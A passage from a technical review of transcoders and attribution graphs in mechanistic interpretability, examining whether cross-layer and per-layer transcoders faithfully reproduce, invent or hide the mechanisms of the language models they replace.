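The fit also depends on how much of the original remains in the surrogate. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues built a CLT for a six-layer model of protein sequences in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026). On sorting proteins into families, the CLT scored 0.82, compared with 0.92 for the original and 0.50 for PLTs. On predicting how mutations affect a protein's function, the CLT scored 0.41, compared with 0.50 for the original and 0.38 for PLTs. For these tests, the researchers fixed the output of every attention head at its value in the original, so correct information entered the surrogate at each layer. When they made the surrogate compute attention from its own reconstructions, errors compounded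 and performance fell substantially, even with only six layers.

### Why one replication reports 98.7% agreement

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which studies how four Qwen-3 models handle a memory of facts about a user, reports the highest agreement with the original model. With per-layer transcoders in place, the top-ranked token matched the original's on 98.7% of prompts for the 0.6B and 14B models, and on 97.3% for the 4B and 8B models. The KL divergence was below 0.003, compared with at least 0.20 for the GPT-2 surrogates without error terms.

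Agreement is much easier to reach on these prompts than on those in *Circuit Tracing*. There were 50 prompts for each of three operations: extracting a fact, deciding what to do with it, and answering a question from memory. Each prompt ends partway through a structured answer, and the test covers only the next token. When the operation is deciding what to do with a fact, the answer has to be ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. An agreement of 98.7% is 148 matches out of 150.

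Easy prompts may not fully explain the agreement, because such a small KL divergence is surprising when transcoders replace every MLP in a network of 28 to 40 layers. The paper builds its circuits from local replacement models, which include error terms, but its description of the agreement test doesn't specify whether they were included. If they were, near-perfect agreement follows by construction, and the few mismatches could come from rounding.

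The answer affects one of the paper's main conclusions. In the smallest model, ablating the ten features that recurred most often in the circuits for extracting a fact did no more damage than ablating random features from the same layers. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* concludes that this model has no detectable circuit for extracting facts, and cites the 98.7% agreement to rule out a poor transcoder as the cause. That argument works if the transcoders achieved the agreement without help from the error terms; otherwise, the missing computation could be in those terms.

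### Testing the graph on the original

Researchers can check a graph directly by changing a feature and seeing whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. They scale the feature's activation up or down, add the resulting change to the original model's MLP outputs, and run the later layers.

*Circuit Tracing* did this for "36+59=" in Haiku. The graph has separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The results support the separation into two paths, but the prediction of the exact last digit was right in only one of two attempts.

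In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in each graph and measured the change in downstream features. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and its actual effect was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the original, or the reverse. The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which effects are large. But the comparison used absolute values, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly predicts if one feature activates or suppresses another, and a rank correlation doesn't test how accurately the graph predicts the size of each effect.

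The strictest test, mentioned earlier, compared the whole local replacement model with the original after the same change to both at one token position. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the lowest possible error is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so nearly all the error at that layer is in the direction of the response rather than its size.

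In later layers, the predicted direction of the change became gradually less accurate, while its predicted size could be far off. The researchers suspect frozen normalization is responsible, since the original model rescales its activations after a change and the local replacement model doesn't. Both models kept their attention patterns fixed, so the test doesn't cover differences between them in how a change would redirect attention.

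Two further results from this test show that measures of fit reveal little about mechanism. Larger CLTs reconstruct activations better, but the largest were slightly less accurate about the direction of the original model's responses, and their errors in the size of the response grew more. CLTs and PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities, despite the large gap in their replacement scores. The PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the change, though their errors built up slightly faster over several layers.

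### Why direct edges almost always pass

Much of the success of interventions on single edges follows from how the interventions are done. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so adding its output at each of them could count its effect twice, once directly and once through the original model's own response at an earlier layer. To avoid this, *Circuit Tracing* calculates the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and holds them fixed during the intervention, so the original model's MLPs can respond only after that range.

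Suppose a researcher multiplies the activation of feature $s$ by $m$ and ends the range just before feature $t$ reads the stream. What $s$ writes at each layer changes by $(m-1)\,a_s W_{\mathrm{dec},s}$. With attention and normalization fixed, this change travels to $t$ through the same linear map that defines the edge, so the input to $t$ changes by exactly

$$(m-1)\,A_{s\to t} .$$

This calculation uses none of the original model's MLPs. The transcoder supplies both the direction the researcher adds and the direction used to measure the result. Two random directions would pass the same test, because moving the residual stream along one changes the reading along the other by an amount that depends only on their dot product. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that such direct effects are "nearly forced" to agree.

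Only the indirect effects of suppressing a feature really test the graph's predictions. Suppose that in the graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the probability of a word. Suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically. Whether C and the word's probability then fall depends on the original model's MLPs, which could respond differently from the transcoder or compensate for the loss. The rank correlation of 0.72 combines direct and indirect influence, so it probably overstates how well the graph predicts indirect effects alone.

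### How the choice of layer and strength weakens the evidence

In most of its case studies, *Circuit Tracing* tried several end points for the range of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Trying several is reasonable because no single range captures everything a cross-layer feature does, but picking the largest result exaggerates the effect. If the true effect were zero and ten end points gave independent random results with a standard deviation of 1, the largest would average about 1.5. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real exaggeration is probably smaller. The test behind the 0.72 correlation avoided this by always using the feature's own layer and the next two.

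Another difficulty is that interventions often have to be strong to have a clear effect. Removing a feature's contribution by setting it to zero often changed the output too little, so researchers usually set features to negative multiples of their normal value. A factor of −1 is twice as large a change as setting the feature to zero, and a factor of −5 is six times as large. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for "say a word with A as its second letter" had only a minor effect at −1 and a clear one at −5.

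The researchers say they have to intervene more strongly because their features capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, since one group of features may contain only one member of a larger family. But interventions at normal strength would also have a weak effect if the mechanism in the graph contributed little to the original model's answer. Strong interventions also increase the risk of activating dormant pathways.

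Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a software library for this method, give an example that is persuasive even though the intervention is strong. Gemma 2, a small Google model, completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains an intermediate group of Texas features. The researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original value. They did this in layers 16 to 21 because every feature involved could have an effect by then. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Merely breaking the model would be unlikely to produce California's capital, so the result is good evidence that the later layers can turn a representation of a state into its capital. It doesn't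 show how much the Texas features contribute at their normal strength.

Other researchers have used stronger controls. Mazur and colleagues decided which graphs to keep before they knew whether the interventions would succeed, and in ten of their experiments the people judging the images didn't know which ones had been altered. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* chose features on one set of prompts, set them to zero on another set, and compared the damage with that from zeroing random features in the same layers. In the 4-billion-parameter model, zeroing ten features from the fact-extraction circuit lowered the probability of the model's chosen token by about 70 percentage points more than zeroing random ones. This is strong evidence that the original model needs the information those ten features carry, but it doesn't test the edges between them in the graph.

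## When does a transcoder show a mechanism that the original lacks?

A transcoder can show a mechanism that the original lacks if that mechanism reproduces the layer's output with fewer active features. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and active features, so a shortcut that the original doesn't use can have a lower total penalty than the original's method. Olah shows this in a toy model where we know exactly what the original does. Tests on language models give reasons to suspect that transcoders show mechanisms the original lacks there too, but most of that evidence has other possible explanations.

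### A feature that memorizes one input

The original in Olah's toy model is a single layer that returns the absolute value of each number in its input, using two ReLU neurons per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each entry of an ordinary input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns almost exactly the right features, two for each entry, with one for its positive part and one for its negative part.

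Olah then repeated one input many times in the training data. This input, $p$, has a 1 in each of its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds

$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. This "datapoint feature" responds to $p$ as a whole and writes the whole answer at once. The ordinary features for the first three entries also changed, so that they stay off when the input is $p$. The original treats $p$ like any other input, so anyone who used this transcoder to explain it would report a memory that it doesn't have.

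A simplified version with round numbers, restricted to inputs with no negative entries, shows how the two models differ. Suppose the datapoint feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. Suppose the ordinary feature for $x_1$ now computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.6x_2-0.6x_3)$, and the features for $x_2$ and $x_3$ have changed in the same way.

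| First three inputs | Original's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

The transcoder matches the original exactly on $p$ and on any input where only one of the three entries is nonzero. But setting the third entry of $p$ to zero also lowers the transcoder's first two outputs, while the original computes each output separately.

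### Why it takes both repetition and a sparsity penalty

The transcoder needs three active features to handle $p$ with the original's method, but only one with the datapoint feature. If the penalty is roughly $s$ for each active feature, and $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the training data, the shortcut lowers the average penalty by about $2rs$. It also causes errors on inputs such as (1, 1, 0), so it lowers the total loss only if $2rs$ is larger than the loss those errors add. If either repetition or the sparsity penalty is absent, the reduction is zero. This fits Olah's finding, after varying both, that their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

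Both conditions are common. Transcoders for language models are trained to be sparse, and large text collections usually contain repeated passages, such as software licences. However, the original model may have memorized the same passages, in which case a datapoint feature would describe the model correctly. To check, a researcher could change one part of a passage and see whether the original's whole response collapses, as it would if the feature were correct, or only the affected part of the response changes.

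### Matching the Jacobian

The outputs of the two models are identical at $p$, but their Jacobians are not. For the first three entries of the simplified example, they are

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A small increase in $x_1$ raises only the first output of the original but all three outputs of the transcoder. The squared difference between the matrices is 6.

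Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds this difference to the training loss, using the random-vector estimate described earlier:

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \text{sparsity penalty} + K\,\|(J_{\mathrm{MLP}}-J_{\mathrm{TC}})\,v\|^2,$$

where $K$ sets the strength of the new term and $v$ is the random vector. If the entries of $v$ are 1 or −1 at random, the squared length in the last term is 12 when all three entries have the same sign and 4 otherwise. The average is 6, as it should be.

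In the toy model, adding this term removed the datapoint feature, though the ordinary features for the first three entries stayed slightly rotated. The term works because a single active feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so it can produce the right output at $p$ but can't respond to three inputs independently. With a strong enough Jacobian term, the resulting error in the slopes raises the loss by more than using the datapoint feature lowers it.

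Training can also reduce the Jacobian term without learning the right mechanism. A feature with large weights and a very negative constant can have a steep slope while barely active. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x-9.99)$ is only 0.01 at $x=1$, but its slope there is 10. A sparsity penalty proportional to activation is tiny for such a feature, so training can add such features just to correct the slopes. Olah found that the tanh penalty described earlier helps significantly. He also suggests penalizing the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

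Even without this loophole, a perfect match may be undesirable, because superposition adds many small side effects to the original's Jacobian, as described earlier. A transcoder that matched all of them would need extra features for effects that probably play no part in the computation we want to explain. Olah therefore recommends improving the match without aiming for a perfect one, but gives no rule for where to stop.

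### Jacobian agreement in a real language model

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured Jacobian agreement in the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*. They compared transcoders with another surrogate, in which each active unit multiplies the layer's input by its own matrix instead of writing a fixed direction. At the same L0, the transcoders' Jacobians agreed with the original's substantially less than the other surrogate's did, and the agreement seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. Larger transcoders generally reconstruct the layer's output better, so here too a better fit didn't come with a more faithful mechanism.

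Part of the difference comes from the transcoder's format. With 50 active features, a transcoder can respond to small changes along at most 50 independent directions, while the other surrogate can respond along many more. This limit makes a transcoder incomplete but doesn't by itself make it show anything false.

Lindsey and colleagues' example of addition is closer to an invented mechanism. Transcoders learned "lookup table" features for individual sums, such as one for "6 + 9 ends in 5". Other research suggests that language models store numbers in a geometric arrangement and add them with simple transformations. If so, the lookup table gives the right answers but replaces the original's single general procedure with many separate facts. The researchers call the description accurate in some sense but say it misses key structure.

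They measured Jacobians but didn't train transcoders to match them, so their results don't show whether Olah's remedy would work outside the toy model.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for invented structure in a different way, by comparing transcoder features with the original's own neurons. They studied 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A neuron in these models multiplies two signals:

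$$a_i = \sigma(w_i^{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_i^{\mathrm{up}}\cdot x).$$

When a neuron is strongly positive, it responds mainly to the direction $w_i^{\mathrm{up}}+w_i^{\mathrm{gate}}$, and when it is strongly negative, mainly to $w_i^{\mathrm{up}}-w_i^{\mathrm{gate}}$. Each neuron therefore counts as two units. A "neuron feature" is a transcoder feature whose read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 (0.6 in some counts) with those of one of these units.

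Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but account for many of the activations. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they were 8.9% of one transcoder's features and 63.8% of its activations. At the same depth in the other transcoders, neuron features accounted for 38% to 83% of activations. They were usually less common in early layers.

The neuron features also account for nearly all of the transcoders' agreement with the original's Jacobian. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active feature, so Shabalin and Piotrowski could calculate the agreement for any group of features. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the whole transcoder's cosine similarity of about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The limit on independent directions doesn't explain the low overall score. When the researchers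 kept only as many of the original's neurons as the transcoder had active features, the same limit applied, but the agreement in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

Copies of neurons have an advantage in this test, because the original's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. But a feature that the original spreads over several neurons should also appear in the Jacobian, as one of its larger components. The score of 0.05 is therefore still evidence that the other features misdescribe how the layer responds to small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test larger interventions, where these features might do better.

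In two open cross-layer transcoders, features that write more to later layers align less with any single neuron (correlations of −0.59 to −0.93). This has been taken as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers would also align poorly with any single neuron, so we can't infer from the correlation whether these features skip steps in the original model's computation.

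### Which features come back with a different random start?

If a feature reflects something in the original network, a second transcoder trained on the same layer should probably find it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They used TopK transcoders, which keep the k most active features on each token (here 64) and set the rest to zero. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with similar reading and writing directions.

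| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Share of these that copy a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

At least about 90% of the neuron features recurred at each of these sizes. Only about 9% of the other features recurred in the smallest transcoder, and about 1% in the largest. Retraining the largest transcoder would therefore replace almost all of its features, except the copies of neurons, even though the layer it models hasn't changed.

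In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, many features also partly kept the arbitrary reading directions they had before training. For features other than neuron features, the median cosine similarity between the starting and final directions was 0.48, while two random directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The reading directions of neuron features ended up unrelated to where they began.

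Shabalin and Piotrowski then started each feature near the reading direction of a neuron. After training, 92% of the features still had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The new transcoder reached the same loss faster. So two transcoders can fit a layer equally well but describe it in very different units, and we can't choose between them by how well they fit.

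These results don't hold for every way of training a transcoder. When Shabalin and Piotrowski used JumpReLU instead of TopK, most active features moved far from their starting directions. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 features recurred across random starts, but only about 13,000 were copies of neurons, so at least 54,000 recurring features don't correspond to any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what these features are.

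Features that recur across transcoders trained from different starting weights could be genuine features that the original spreads over many neurons. They could also be unfaithful features that come from the training data. Olah's datapoint feature arises from a repeated datapoint and the sparsity penalty, so it would presumably appear whatever the starting weights. A feature that doesn't recur isn't necessarily invented, because two transcoders might divide the same broad concept into different narrow ones, and both divisions could be correct.

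Readable features don't establish that a transcoder's mechanism exists in the original model either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. These features scored 0.88 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones. The restricted autoencoders also did about as well at editing facts in a model's answers. The study covers sparse autoencoders, not transcoders, but the TopK results suggest that the same check would be worth running on transcoders.

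### Pruned neurons against transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski also asked how much the transcoders' extra features help reproduce the original's predictions. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B this worked badly, with an FVU above 1. They then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. As mentioned earlier, this gave a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a considerably higher FVU. Adding more correction terms lowered the FVU but not the KL.

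They conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. But the comparison probably favours the neurons. They trained the correction partly to reduce KL, and researchers usually don't train transcoders that way. Doing so substantially lowered the KL of the GPT-2 transcoders described earlier. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) retrains transcoders on KL for this reason before comparing them with a different kind of surrogate. Until someone compares the pruned neurons with transcoders retrained this way, we can't say how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the training.

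Even a lower KL wouldn't show that the other features are absent from the original model, because a feature could correctly describe part of a layer's output that later layers don't use.

### Addition, word pairs and the colour red

Three smaller studies by Shabalin and Piotrowski look at what individual features do, and they give a more mixed picture.

Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. In a transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write in the same directions as those neurons, including 24 that were not closely aligned with any one neuron and 63 that were. The researchers subtracted the features' contributions from the original MLP's output and measured how often the model still added correctly.

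| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 less aligned features | no noticeable change |
| The 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They call the 24 features artifacts of incomplete training because removing them alone had no effect. But in the last two rows, removing them along with the 63 aligned features causes a further drop of 45 percentage points compared with removing the 63 alone. The 24 features therefore seem to carry part of the signal for addition, and losing that part apparently has no effect as long as the rest remains. They may still be a clumsy description of what the neurons do, but, as with backup components, removing them alone can't show that they are irrelevant.

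Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at representing common word pairs, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best feature for each of 1,500 pairs and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the right pair for 76% of the transcoder features and for almost none of the neurons. The success rate depended heavily on training. For Qwen 3 4B, it was 22% with one type of transcoder and 3% with a plain TopK transcoder. The features detect these pairs, but this test does not show that the original's MLP computes anything with them. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain how far the original represents the pairs.

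In the third study, Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active, none of which responded only to "red". One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and another to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had features whose strongest examples were all the word "red", including two that weren't copies of any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski largely rebuilt the direction that one of these features writes by combining four neurons, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest neuron alone. The transcoder seems to have made a real combination of neurons easier to read. This is a single case, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the evidence as weak, but it is a reason not to assume that every feature without a matching neuron represents something the original model lacks.

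### Tests where the true units are known

These results would be easier to interpret if we knew which units the original uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories to make this possible. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active on each token can affect its output. Most of the neurons are easy to interpret, and the MLP's output is exactly the sum of the eight active neurons' contributions.

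They then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. For each true neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar writing direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder did better in every variation they tried, including versions with the wrong number of active features. This is good evidence that imitating a layer's computation constrains the features more than rebuilding its output does.

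An average cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, even though conditions were nearly ideal and the reconstruction error was only 1%. The average could mean that all the directions are moderately wrong, or that most are nearly right and the rest have no match. It also gives little direct evidence about whether the transcoder invented features. Measuring that would require starting from each learned feature and looking for a matching true neuron, rather than starting from the true neurons.

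Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a related test on a real language model, training smaller MLPs to imitate a 10,240-neuron layer of Gemma 3 4B. Like transcoders, these imitators were trained to match the layer's output, but they had ordinary neurons and no sparsity penalty. One neuron in the original responds to an opening bracket before an aside. In an imitator with 2,560 neurons, no neuron had similar weights. One neuron detected brackets before citations, but it pushed the output the wrong way along the original neuron's direction. The imitator reproduced the original neuron's effect mainly through neurons for other punctuation and digits, and the neuron for long dashes was enough to produce it alone. An explanation of the imitator would give the dash neuron a role that it doesn't have in the original, where a single neuron produces the effect.

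## When does a transcoder hide a mechanism that the original uses?

A transcoder hides a mechanism if it reproduces the original model's activations but skips one of the model's steps. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are especially prone to this, because a feature in an early layer can directly write the results of much later layers. A mechanism can also disappear when the attribution graph treats attention as fixed, or when part of the computation ends up in error nodes.

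### A two-step circuit that becomes a lookup table

The clearest case comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which grew out of a one-week research sprint and appeared on the forum LessWrong and then at the ICML conference in 2026. Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) with two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

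$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. A single neuron in the second layer then computes

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A CLT with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced the outputs of both layers. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when a pair did not differ and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) also reproduced the outputs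 perfectly, but their second layer read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the original's does.

One can write such a lookup table by hand:

$$i=\sum_{s=\pm1}\ \sum_{t=\pm1}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(a-b)+t(c-d)-3\big).$$

This formula computes the answer directly from the inputs, with one term for each "true" case. It gives the same output as the original on all 16 inputs and on every fractional input between −1 and 1.

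One reader suggested showing that the CLT fails on inputs other than 1 and −1. The trained CLT might well fail there, since its weights need not match the formula. Given the agreement above, though, the formula itself would fail only on inputs beyond the usual range. With $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, for example, the original gives 1 and the formula gives 0. An intervention exposes the difference on an ordinary input. If we set $e$ to zero when the original is using it to answer "true", the original's answer changes to "false", but the formula's answer stays the same because it doesn't use $e$.

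Another reader asked whether the skipped step matters, given that one layer can compute the function. Lange replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original solved the task, and the original takes two steps.

### Why training makes skipping cheap

The CLT already needs some active features in the first layer to reproduce that layer's output. Once a feature is active, having it write to later layers as well adds little to the sparsity penalty. A TopK transcoder limits only the number of active features, so the extra writing does not count toward that limit.

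The penalty in *Circuit Tracing* does charge for it, but at a discount. It depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length $w$ to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{w^2+w^2+\dots+w^2}=w\sqrt N .$$

Writing to nine layers therefore costs three times as much as writing to one, whereas nine separate features would cost nine times as much.

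The tanh in that penalty increases the discount. Suppose a feature writes to one layer and the number inside the tanh is 2. Its penalty is then 0.964. If the feature instead wrote equally to four layers, the number would double to 4 and the penalty would rise to 0.999. The three extra layers would add 0.035 to the total penalty, while a new feature of the original size in a later layer would add 0.964.

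A lookup table needs a feature for every relevant combination of inputs, which Lange and colleagues acknowledge may make shortcuts impractical in larger problems. Even in their toy model, the shortcut was not obviously the sparsest solution. An average of 1.25 of the original's five neurons are active across the 16 inputs, compared with about two features in the trained CLT. A transcoder that copied the neurons would therefore have been sparser, provided it had constant terms to supply any offsets. The toy model shows that training can produce a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence about how strongly the sparsity penalty favours one.

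### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

No one knows the true circuit in a real language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for signs that CLTs move computation into early layers. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active at a time. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. They trained the PLTs jointly in the same way, but these had similar numbers of active features in every layer. The CLT's imbalance therefore can't be explained simply by GPT-2's first layer being harder to reproduce.

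They then built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. For each layer, they measured the share of positive contributions to the model's top answer that came from features in that layer and earlier ones. (They give the number of prompts as 60 in the text and 45 in a chart caption.) The share grew steadily with depth when they used PLTs, but with a CLT, nearly all of the positive contributions came from features in the first two layers.

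Both results fit the theory, but they would also appear if the CLT were working as intended. Suppose the original detects a name in its first layer and every later layer amplifies it. A CLT should then record the name once, in the first layer, and write it to the later ones. Lange and colleagues concede that a feature legitimately persisting through ten layers can look identical to a shortcut past nine of them. The measure adds to the ambiguity because it assigns each contribution to the layer where a feature reads, even if the feature writes twenty layers later. The Gemma transcoders also came from two groups, so they probably differ in more than their architecture.

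Comparing outputs may not show which type of transcoder is right. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two types behaved very similarly when they replaced MLPs in an image model.

### Two accounts of the same licence

The most striking disagreement concerns the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty.

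In the PLT graph, two groups of features combine to produce the word. One promotes any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar, and memory only adds a correction. In the CLT graph, the main features connect mostly to first- and second-layer features that identify particular tokens or are active on almost everything. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense group in this graph. On this account, the model relies entirely on memorization.

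The researchers tested the present-tense features on other text. The features were active in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Multiplying the features by −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. This is good evidence that the original can use this direction to choose a verb's form. It doesn't establish how much the direction normally contributes to the memorized answer, because multiplying the features by −0.7 is a larger change than removing them.

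Lange and colleagues say that the CLT could be correct here. Gemma might retrieve the licence from a shallow lookup table, and the intermediate steps might be artifacts of the PLTs. One reader objected that the example shows only that this CLT missed a feature in the middle layers. Lange answered that this was the point, and that the training loss makes such omissions systematic. But a CLT can also miss a feature because it is too small or poorly trained, and separating these causes would require CLTs that differ only in the penalty. Lange also said that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, which he could not yet explain. If CLTs were biased towards lookup tables, memorized text should be the easiest for them.

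### What collapsing steps gains and loses

*Circuit Tracing* had already described this risk for the Copenhagen prompt, where the CLT collapsed a seven-step chain. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions, so if the original model uses them, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt.

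But collapsing repeated steps makes graphs easier to read. It also makes tracing more robust, because if a PLT misses one feature in the chain, the trace loses everything before it. If each of seven PLTs had a 90% chance of capturing its step, independently of the others, they would capture the whole chain only 48% of the time.

To tell useful merging from a skipped step, Lange and colleagues suggest stopping a later layer in the original model from reading what an earlier layer wrote for the feature in question. The behaviour should survive if the two layers were only adding to the same feature, and break if the later layer was transforming the earlier one's result.

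They also propose several changes to training, none of which they had systematically tested:

- Penalize large differences in the number of active features between layers. This could force a transcoder to invent features for a layer that does very little.
- Let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers needs about 400 sets of decoder vectors instead of 3,240, so training is also cheaper. Shortcuts within the window remain possible.
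- Reward features whose activations follow those of real neurons in the same layer.
- Add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately, so that writing to $N$ layers costs $N$ times as much. Lange and colleagues consider this the most promising experiment for the near term.

A reader who briefly tried adding up the lengths on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how unevenly active features were spread across layers, and found the constant inside the tanh harder to set. The tanh may explain why so little changed. In the earlier example, a feature that writes equally to four layers would now have 8 inside the tanh instead of 4, but its penalty would rise only from 0.999 to 1.000. To penalize a feature properly for each layer it writes to, the penalty would have to apply tanh to each layer's length before adding. One informal trial can't rule the remedy out, but no one has yet shown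 that it works.

### What frozen attention leaves out

PLT graphs avoid the shortcuts across layers, but like CLT graphs, they take the attention pattern as given. Both therefore show what information moved between words, but not why the model attended to those words.

For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has direct edges from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". These edges show that the model copied the name, but they leave out the central part of the mechanism, which is that the model chose this name because the word before it was "Aunt".

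The omission is worse when the choice requires knowledge. *Circuit Tracing* asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. A separate investigation found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that they were crucial. The graph could not include them because they influence the answer by directing attention. *Circuit Tracing* calls its graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

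Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied much of the missing explanation. An attention head decides where to look by computing a score for each pair of positions. The score depends on the vector $x_q$ at the position that is looking (the query) and the vector $x_k$ at the position it might look at (the key). If we write both vectors as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

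$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j\big)+\text{terms with constants and errors}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of the query and key features, $u_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix from the head's own weights. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, and researchers examine the largest.

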